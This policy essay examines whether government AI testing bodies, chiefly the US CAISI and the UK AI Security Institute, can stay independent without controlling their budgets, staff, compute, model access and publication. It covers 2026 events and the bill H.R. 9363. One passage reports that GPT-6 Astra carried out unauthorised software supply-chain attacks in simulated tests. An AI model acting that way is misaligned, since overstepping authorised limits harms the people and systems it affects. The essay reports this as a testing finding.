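# Can a government AI testing body be independent without control of its own budget and resources?

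## What a government testing body depends on, and who can withhold it

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and software agents, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its staff check, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the best-known examples. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, now belong to an international network that develops shared testing methods. Most of these bodies are part of a parent department, a ministry or agency that supplies their money and staff. The British institute describes itself as a directorate of its ministry.

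Few government testing bodies can force a company to do anything. When Britain set up its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out a regulator's role, saying that the new body would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Such a body produces findings. If someone else can decide whether a finding is produced, how accurate it is or who reads it, the body has little influence left. This is why it matters who controls its budget and other resources.

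### How a model test runs

Before the company hands anything over, staff choose a model and design the test. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, wrote that it lacked the capacity to test every released model and picked those with the highest estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes a kind of preregistration in which staff document, review and approve the experiments and draft the report, including the headline statements they expect, before they connect the model. Release dates are often so close that no time remains to design tests once access begins.

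The company then grants access, which varies in depth. At the most basic level, testers send questions through the same interface as any customer. The AI Security Institute also asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, because testers learn little about what a model knows when it declines to answer. It asks to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen tasks. In September 2025 the institute credited the developers Anthropic and OpenAI with in-depth access of this sort, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

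Testing proceeds in tiers, under a scheme the AI Security Institute called an ideal still in progress. Light tests are automated question sets and tasks that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in some dangerous ability, staff spend another one to two weeks working manually to get better performance from the model and devise new attacks on its safeguards. In the most thorough tier, which takes several weeks, specialists probe the model at length ("red teaming"), and researchers may compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. A company that gives testers only ten days with its model before release therefore rules out the most thorough tier before release, even if it doesn't intend to.

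The staff then score the results, partly by using other AI models whose scores they calibrate against those of human experts. They report back to the company, ideally early enough for it to fix a weak safeguard. Finally, they publish some of the results. The AI Safety Institute promised to publish only "a select portion", restricting proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and it keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them. These are good reasons to withhold information, but outsiders can't tell whether something was left out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

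### Five resources and who holds them

A government body that tests AI models needs money, skilled staff, computing power, access to the models and permission to publish. Different people usually control each of these.

A legislature grants the money, and the parent department normally divides it up. The money may come with a condition. For example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised its institute a steady annual sum for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed that much.

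A testing body needs skilled people, who are scarce and whom the companies under test also want to hire. Its parent department controls its posts and pay scales, and the companies decide what to offer the same people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the British government has recruited strong technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. Companies may also lend staff to the testing body, which the British government planned for from the start.

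The amount of computing power a testing body has can change its results. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, varied how many tokens (fragments of text) a model could process on each task before being stopped. It estimated the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. No model could finish one simulated attack, roughly 20 hours' work for an expert, with a limit below 30 million. On a test of health questions, by contrast, every model levelled off within its usual limit. But in hacking and software, a tester short of computing power can follow good practice and still publish a figure that greatly understates a model's ability.

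The company that built a model controls access to it, and British testers have no legal power to demand that access. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time, and nobody is obliged to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. A foreign government can also restrict access. In autumn 2026 the US administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back until American officials had judged them secure. It then reversed the policy for Britain, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

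Several parties usually control what a testing body can publish. The parent department can decide what goes out under the government's name, a company can insist on commercial confidentiality, and security officials can classify material.

### Independent of whom, and on whose terms

Political scientists who study regulators distinguish formal independence, which is legal protection from outside direction, from actual independence, which is how freely a body works in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists indicators of each. Those for formal independence are how long the head serves and who can dismiss them, whether politicians can overturn decisions, where the budget comes from and who controls staffing. Those for actual independence are how often officials meet politicians, how many people move between the regulator and politics, and how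 much influence politicians have on the budget.

A regulator's independence in practice can differ from its formal independence. Gilardi and Maggetti report that, among 16 European regulators, Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. A one-point rise in the formal score was associated with a 0.37-point rise in the actual score, but the standard error was 0.43, so the result is compatible with either no link or a strong one. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) used the appointment of agency heads in Western Europe as a proxy for actual independence and found that formal independence mattered, as did the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change. So a statute probably helps, but it is poor evidence on its own of how a body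 behaves. Both studies covered regulators that already had their own legal existence, whereas a directorate of a ministry starts with much less formal independence.

Independence from government is also different from independence from the companies under test. Gilardi and Maggetti score them separately, and a body can do well on one and badly on the other. For AI testers, independence from companies matters more than usual, because the companies supply the systems being tested. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, therefore define independent evaluation as free of undue influence from developers and from whoever provides the means of testing. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep going over time.

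Adan and colleagues use *design authority* to mean the power to decide what to test, by what method and how to score the results. *Infrastructure authority* is their term for control over the computing power, data, funding and model access on which a test depends. They count an evaluator as having infrastructure authority only over resources that a provider cannot take back at will during the funded period. By that rule, a research grant counts as the evaluator's own and a company's free computing credits count only in part. Model access under a voluntary agreement would not count, however generous the company has been so far. In the African projects they examined, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence, though that result follows partly from their definitions.

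### Where pressure can enter a public budget

A public budget passes through five steps: request, grant, release, spending and audit. The example here is the American process, which is well documented. Other countries differ in the details and in who controls each step.

The testing body requests money from its parent department, which then submits a request to the central budget office. In the United States, that office is the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Planning starts about 18 months before the budget year, and departments usually submit their requests 13 months before it, according to *The Executive Budget Process Timeline*, by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The department can cut the testing body's share before any legislator sees a figure, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

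The long lead time can leave a testing body underfunded even when everyone means well. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the computing power a task needs grows almost in proportion to its length. At that pace, tasks would become about 14 times longer over 18 months and need perhaps 6 to 14 times as much computing power. Falling prices offset some of this increase, but a tester who asked for a sensible computing budget at the start of the cycle may still find it far too small when the money arrives.

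**Grant.** The legislature then votes an appropriation, a grant of money that usually lasts one year. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* quotes the US constitutional rule that no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation. The President's budget is only a set of recommendations to Congress. The vote often comes late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Process Timeline*, Congress commonly passes a stopgap law in late September, extends it, and settles the final figures between December and May. Stopgaps generally continue last year's spending, so a body that wants to start a new line of tests has to wait.

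Annual funding is the norm outside the United States too. Of the 48 regulators in 26 countries surveyed for the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), 88 per cent received their budgets annually. The OECD considers this a possible source of undue influence. A head who must request funding every year has a reason to consider how the people who decide the budget will react to this year's report.

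**Release.** In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget must release granted money before an agency can spend it. This step is known as apportionment, and the office can release the money in instalments or attach conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Budget Process* lists the transparency of these decisions among the matters that Congress may want to examine. For a testing body, a short delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If the body has three weeks to test a model before it launches and the money arrives in the fourth, the test cannot happen before launch.

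**Spending.** The body now signs contracts, hires people and pays bills. Its parent department may be able to move money to another programme, delay approval of a new post or send a computing contract back for further review. A ring-fenced budget, which the department may not move elsewhere, prevents the transfer but does not make anyone sign the contract.

**Audit.** Auditors check whether the body spent its money lawfully and well. If they judge this by the number of tests per million spent, they reward quick automated tests over weeks of expert probing. An audit can also protect the body, since it may be the only time an outsider notices money that never arrived.

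These steps overlap. The American budget cycle takes about two and a half years, and agencies deal with three budget years at once, according to the US Department of Education's *Budget Process*. A testing body in such a system always has a budget request pending with people its next report might embarrass.

### The claim, and the case for ministerial control

The cases in the coming sections test the claim that whoever controls a testing body's resources can control its findings. In its strong form, the claim is that the holder of the resources can obtain a particular conclusion. A more modest form is that the holder can determine which findings ever exist, by paying for some tests and not others, and can make the testers cautious without giving any instructions. Adan and colleagues draw on research that describes this caution among academics who depend on industry's computers. These academics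 avoid results that might lose them future access, even though nobody censors them. The holder can thus gain *operational direction*, meaning decisions about what to test, how to test it, what to conclude and what to publish, while the testers formally keep it.

Dependence does not always stop a testing body from publishing unfavourable findings. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (tampering with code that other programs rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute published this while it relied on goodwill for access to such models. However, we can't tell from the published reports how many others were shortened or dropped.

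There is also a serious case for leaving the budget with ministers. Someone must answer for public money, and voters can remove a minister but not a laboratory director. The OECD, which favours independent regulators, holds that independence must not weaken accountability. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that coordination with the White House may make policy more consistent across government, though at some risk to regulatory outcomes. Another piece from the institute observes that independent agencies have often lagged in rigorous economic analysis. These arguments are strongest for agencies that make binding rules. A body that only reports its findings makes fewer decisions for which a minister would need to answer, although it does spend public money and handle dangerous information.

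Closeness to ministers can give a testing body access and support that are hard to secure with a budget alone. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run some tests, because testing on national security matters requires very sensitive knowledge. The same government gave its institute priority on a national supercomputer and built on an initial £100 million in funding. When American policy interfered with British access in 2026, the minister for AI reportedly lobbied for the reversal that followed. A director with a guaranteed budget but no minister would have had less influence in Washington.

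Secure funding has its own dangers. One is that tests go stale as models improve, and a body that never has to justify its budget has less reason to replace them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns testers to watch for "saturated" tests, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer separate them. Another danger is capture, in which an industry comes to shape the body that oversees it. Testers talk constantly with a handful of companies, borrow their staff and may one day work for them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which deals with monitoring for loss of control over AI, accepts that gifts of computing power, model access and seconded staff are necessary in practice, but calls for explicit agreements to keep them from influencing priorities or publication.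 A ministry that checks the testers' work might notice capture early, but it might share the companies' interests, particularly if it also promotes the AI industry.

Legal separation also does little by itself to make a regulator independent. A regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one outside it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016), which also describes regular feedback between regulators and government as valuable. Accountability for money and freedom over findings are compatible in principle, because a minister can defend a total budget before a legislature without approving any of the conclusions. But a decision about the total can turn into a decision about particular tests.

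### An invented example

A hypothetical testing body has a budget of 10 million a year (all figures here are illustrative). It spends 6 million on 40 staff, including 16 specialists in biology, chemistry and hacking. It spends another 2.5 million on computing and 1.5 million on overheads such as secure offices. It tests ten models a year. Each model gets a light automated test, which uses 50,000 worth of computing, and a long test as an agent working through multi-step tasks, which uses 200,000.

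If the parent department cuts the testing body's budget by 2 million, or 20 per cent, halfway through planning the year, the whole cut falls on computing because salaries and the lease are fixed. The 500,000 left for computing pays for ten light tests and no agent tests. The director could instead use the money to run the agent tests with a low token limit, but the models would then look weaker than they are. Either way, the cut affects the body's results without anyone altering a finding.

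| What someone withholds | Who usually can | What stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million of the money | Legislature, budget office or parent department | All ten agent tests | Light tests and expert probing |
| The 16 specialists | Parent department, by freezing posts; companies, by hiring them away | Expert probing and studies with human volunteers | Automated tests, with nobody to judge whether a worrying answer would work |
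| All computing power | Parent department or the operator of a shared computer | Light tests and agent tests | Expert probing through the company's own interface |
| One company's models before release | The company or its home government | All pre-release tests of those models | Tests after release, and tests of other companies' models |
| Permission to publish | Parent department, security officials or, by contract, the company | No test at all | Every test, with results that only officials and the company see |

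A guaranteed budget would have saved the agent tests and, with freedom over pay, might have kept the specialists. It would not help when a company refuses to cooperate. The body would still have all 10 million, and the company would lose little by refusing. Nor would a guaranteed budget get a report published if a minister had decided to withhold it.

Each case in the following sections therefore answers the same five questions:

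1. Who sets the amount of money?
2. Who can withhold it once it has been set?
3. Who directs the work?
4. Who decides on publication?
5. What happened when the findings were unwelcome?

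## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the main office in the American government that tests AI models before companies release them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June 2025, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the renamed center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Congress has never established the center in law, as FedScoop has pointed out, so a secretary can rename or reorganise it without anyone else's approval.

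The center's duties appear on its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the center took in autumn 2026. Staff make voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and compare American models with those of rival countries. They can't compel a company to hand over a model. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined in May 2026.

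### Ten million dollars and a loan

Congress funds the center through a small item in NIST's appropriation. For fiscal 2024 it allowed NIST "up to $10 million" to set up the institute, while cutting NIST's total budget by nearly 12 per cent, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. The wording set no minimum, so NIST could spend less on the institute, and the cut gave it a reason to. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked for another $10 million in that budget round but didn't get it.

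The center's funding was still $10 million in fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of what the center's British counterpart receives.

A further $10 million came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to improve the federal government's computer systems. The General Services Administration (GSA) announced the award in July 2024 in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*. The money was meant to fund building evaluation tools, testing models and their safeguards, writing guidance and doing research. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes it as a loan split across two years, which brought the center's funds for 2026 to about $15 million. Stevens had called it a one-time grant,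 while GSA called it an investment and gave no repayment terms.

The loan gave the center the same amount that Congress had just refused, but unlike an appropriation, the center has to repay it out of later budgets. On a hypothetical five-year schedule for repaying the full sum, the center would owe $2 million a year, a fifth of its annual grant, and would have to test less unless Congress raised the grant. The fund also pays in instalments and oversees projects while they run, so its board is another group of officials who can withhold money. Because the loan runs out, it is a poor basis for hiring permanent specialists.

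### April to July 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. This is consistent with concern about conflicts of interest, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, reports that some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. In either case, the White House exerted control through appointments. Several outlets reported the removal, and the Commerce Department named Chris Fall as his successor about a week later, but the accounts of the motive rely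 on unnamed officials.

The center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. A week later the details had reportedly disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which logged the dates, labelled the report as unverified and from a single source, but later accounts support it. Transformer reports that the department took the details down without explanation. According to the Hindustan Times, White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. This was control over what the center published, although the notice contained no test results. Testing seems to have continued, since two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in July that it was still examining new models.

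President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order.

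The evidence for this instruction is fairly good, though nobody has released a written order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the Journal's sources were unnamed. The White House's reply praised Cairncross and described AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort", but did not deny the report. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took the report seriously enough to write to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June. His letter, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), praises the NSA's expertise and asks that the center's work be published "to the extent possible".

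The halt was shorter and narrower than some coverage suggests. On 17 July CAISI (2026), as the center was then known, released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which it had completed nine days earlier. On 23 July it and the UK AISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which examined another Chinese model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Both publications use American models only for comparison. The center has also returned to issuing technical guidance, and NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on its draft advice for measuring how much AI increases what a person can do. NIST has not resumed posting separate assessments of new American models on its pages.

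Some findings about Chinese models may also have gone unpublished. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. The center reportedly left this subject out of its latest evaluations, and its summary of GLM-5.2 covers hacking, biology and resistance to manipulation but not censorship. A shortage of time or staff might explain the omission, as might diplomacy with China, but a wish to spare American companies embarrassment can't.

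Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure, and that a department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary. When the department appointed him in April, it said that he "brings the scientific leadership needed" for the job, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, which found no official explanation for his exit. There is much less evidence that the White House forced out Fall than that it forced out Burns. The vacancy still matters because Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the center and has since led both the testing body and the agency that supervises it.

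### August to November 2026

In August members of Congress questioned the administration, which was all they could do without passing a law. On 4 August a group of senators complained to the administration about "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models, in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026). Nine days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. He asked for the specific justification for the two directors' departures, the removed agreements and the blocked reports by 1 September. The letter is public, but its premises are less certain than its contents because Khanna takes them from press reports and treats Fall's exit as another dismissal. As a member of the minority party, he can't compel an answer.

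The center then changed its name for the second time in sixteen months. Trump had decided in September to call AI "super intelligence", and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a general page about its AI work, was last edited on 30 September 2026, which suggests that the agency adopted the new term around then. No statute fixes the center's name, so changing it required none of the usual means of control. Nothing indicates that the change affected a test.

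On 4 October, the president announced a new group to coordinate federal AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The group reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

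A month later the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It did not identify the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. This is the most thinly sourced of the year's events, but if true it would be one of the most important, because an informal arrangement leaves no document that Congress or a court could examine.

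### National security and the case for closeness

The administration wants tighter control because it now sees testing as a security matter. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed report on how far a model gets and which safeguards fail could help an attacker choose a tool. The NSA also has classified information about real attacks that a civilian laboratory lacks. Another argument is that several agencies testing the same models separately would waste scarce specialists and give companies conflicting instructions.

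Security is a good reason to withhold some results, but a weaker reason to stop a whole series of reports. The center could have published scores while keeping attack methods secret, as the British institute does. In July, the center did report that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks. The administration might answer that Moonshot AI, Kimi K3's developer, was about to let anyone download the model, so a public warning would help defenders more than attackers. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why officials took down a notice that only named three companies.

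Rivalry inside the government is another possible explanation. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the June order gave a new group work the center was already doing, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. A security memorandum from the same week named security officials, but not the center, in its passage on AI threats. The explanation that companies wanted the center silenced is too simple, at least for OpenAI, which lobbied to preserve the center's power.

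Critics of the reported link to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being close to the White House could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. Events in June partly support the point about prominence. By the time the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and the center had apparently run its own tests days earlier. Yet Transformer reported that the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, and the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence. A testing body with direct access to those people might have had more.

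The hoped-for financial benefit has not yet materialized. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly because private employers pay its experts much more. He said this weeks after the halt in publication, so the same administration evidently supported a bigger budget for the center while controlling its output.

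### What a larger budget would have changed

Nobody appears to have cut or withheld the center's money in 2026. Its grant stayed at $10 million while its leadership, publications and name changed. For each event, the table compares a budget of $100 million, the sum Obernolte favours, with a legal rule that might have applied instead.

| Event | Lever | Likely effect of $100 million a year | Rule that might have prevented it |
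|---|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal, April | Appointment | None | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated causes |
| Company agreements taken down, May | Publication | None | A duty to publish agreements |
| Halt to assessments, June | Publication | None | Final say over publication for the center's director |
| Fall's exit and the vacancy, July | Appointment | Perhaps a quicker replacement, if pay rose too | A deadline for filling the post |
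| New name, autumn | Executive control of an office without a statute | None | A name fixed in law |
| Informal reporting, November | Reporting line | Less reason to seek favour in return for funds | A reporting line fixed in law |

More money might have helped indirectly. Transformer observes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their mid-2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. A center that found more flaws would have more allies among companies and in Congress, and ministers or presidents face more opposition when they sideline a body whose work others rely on. But a larger output would also give officials more to control, and the instruction in June would have applied regardless of how many reports the center had produced.

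The center's experience therefore fits the more modest claim about resources better than the strong one. Its small budget limits what it can discover, but officials controlled its publications through their ordinary authority over a government office, without threatening its funding. The public record also doesn't link any of these steps to a particular unwelcome finding. The June instruction covered the assessments in general. Outsiders know that the White House was able to stop a report, but they don't know what the unpublished assessments contain, so they can't tell whether it stopped one because of what the testers had found.

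### H.R. 9363: what the bill would change

Obernolte and four colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June 2026. The clauses below come from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the revised text the committee took up a week later.

The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST no later than 60 days after it became law. A future secretary could no longer abolish or rename the center on their own. But it would remain an office of NIST with no separate legal existence, and the bill expressly denies its director any power to make or enforce rules.

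The Secretary of Commerce "may" study whether to move the center to another agency in the department or make it a separate agency there. The study would also recommend powers and funding, and Congress would receive it within 30 days. Because the study is optional, the Secretary, who now controls the center, could decide never to examine whether to loosen that control. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center out of the department, to Energy, State or War, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might find safety warnings inconvenient.

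The Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint a suitably experienced director within three months. The text sets no fixed term and does not limit dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns. The deadline applies only to the initial appointment, not to later vacancies like the one Fall left.

The director could evaluate American and foreign systems, plus any other "relevant" system of their choosing, which would give them real control over what the center tests. Companies would still take part voluntarily. The director would have to consult the White House science office, the intelligence agencies and several departments, but none of them would have a veto. Intelligence and cybersecurity officials would have more influence over which systems the law covers, because the director would have to define those systems "in coordination with" them.

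The director "may" publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This clause is the most relevant to June 2026 because it gives the decision to the director, not the Secretary or the White House. A director who received an instruction like the one in June 2026 would therefore have a legal basis for refusing. But the director has no duty to publish, and the Secretary could replace a director who insisted on publishing. NIST's usual internal review would also apply where the director found it practicable.

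The center would need a company's consent to disclose information the company had supplied, and no level of government could use that information to regulate the company. The text leaves unclear whether this covers test scores. They are not obviously information a company "supplied", but a developer could argue that results from its private version of a model depend on what it had shared.

The director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the science office. This access would then rest on a public rule, which seems preferable to the informal arrangement reported in November. The director would have no similar right to send findings directly to Congress, which would instead receive an annual report from the Secretary.

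The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's. That addresses the problem Kratsios described on a small scale.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only sets a maximum, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could appropriate less, or nothing. The money would go to the Secretary to carry out the law, and the bill has no protection against delays in releasing it. The Secretary's annual report would have to list the center's budget separately, which would at least let lawmakers notice a cut.

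The whole section would lapse five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill before the end of 2026, the center would lose its legal basis by the end of 2031, at least nine months before the last authorised budget year ends. Its staff would spend the final years seeking renewal from politicians who might dislike their reports.

The bill would protect the center's existence far better than its leadership. A director could rely on the publication clause only as long as the Secretary kept them in the job. American law on dismissing agency heads, illustrated by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau case, therefore matters more here than the $20 million.

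### The $100 million amendment and the Great American AI Act

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none on 25 June. Its *Full Committee Markup* lists the amendments. Members added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on tracking how far AI can carry out AI research by itself, but they added no money. Obernolte proposed and withdrew an amendment raising the authorisation to $100 million a year, then another that would have let the center hire enough experts for its duties. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and "reimbursement of loans", which may have referred to the modernisation fund's $10 million.

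Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but said nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer's sources said a House rule stops such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that ceiling was $20 million. These explanations are compatible, and Lofgren also said she would have backed the increase, so hostility to the center's findings had little to do with its small budget.

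The $100 million amendment has no formal standing now. Babin promised to work on the number, and Obernolte said he expected a better estimate before the bill reached the full House. In July he still put the real need at about $100 million. As of August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, listed the committee's vote as the latest action on the bill.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the center a legal basis and authorise the same $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Transformer reports that one section would move the center out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The center would also license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one to check that they met the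 draft's requirements to publish risk assessments. They would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Licensing would give the center power over who judges the companies, so those companies would have a stronger motive to influence it. The draft provides five times as much money as H.R. 9363 but for half as long, so the center would have to seek renewed funding after three years.

The draft's prospects are poor. It would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats considered that part too broad. In July Transformer reported that its sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass separate pieces instead, including H.R. 9363. The section on moving the center might return after the November elections. According to MeriTalk, a Senate bill from February, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also write the center into law. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee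 in 2024 but went no further. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

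## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has several times the budget of the American center, and companies have usually let it examine their models before release. But its legal position is just as weak. Parliament has never passed a law establishing it, so no statute guarantees its existence, remit, budget or freedom to publish, and it can't compel companies to cooperate.

Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and abolished the department. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (July 2026) announced in one sentence that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Burnham needed no vote in Parliament to move it. The official page *AI Security Institute* now lists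 the institute under the Cabinet Office, although the institute's own website still named the abolished department at the end of November.

Both departments have been responsible for promoting AI as well as testing it. The government's page for the *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, Oliver Ilott, listed him as responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute. The Cabinet Office took over the institute, the government's AI strategy and the use of AI across the civil service at the same time. An official who has promised ministers that AI will improve public services has some reason to dislike a report that a popular model is unsafe.

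### Directors, publications and Parliament

The parent department recruits the director, who is a civil servant. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 and named Ilott's office as the contact for candidates. Civil service rules require fair and open competition, which limits a minister's ability to install an ally. The rules offer less protection once the director is in post. The advertisement described a minimum stay of three years as an expectation that bound neither side.

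The director shares control with a chief research officer of equal rank, who leads on scientific direction while the director handles policy, national security and operations. This gives the testers a senior scientist to defend their methods, though both leaders still work for the same department.

Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as a long-standing government adviser who helped establish the institute. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both jobs at the end of September to become the institute's vice-chair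 and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce.

Gilardi and Maggetti treat such movement between a regulator and politics as a sign of low independence, and the institute would score badly on that measure. But these people know how ministers make decisions, and nothing in the public record suggests that any of them altered a result. No British government has removed a director after four days, as the White House reportedly did at the American center.

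No law specifies who approves the institute's publications. The institute posts reports on its own website, including September's unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra. But a minister who objected to a report could tell officials to withhold it, and the director would have no statute to cite against the instruction. The Civil Service Code requires officials to base their advice on evidence, which would help a director who refused to change a result but does not create a right to publish it.

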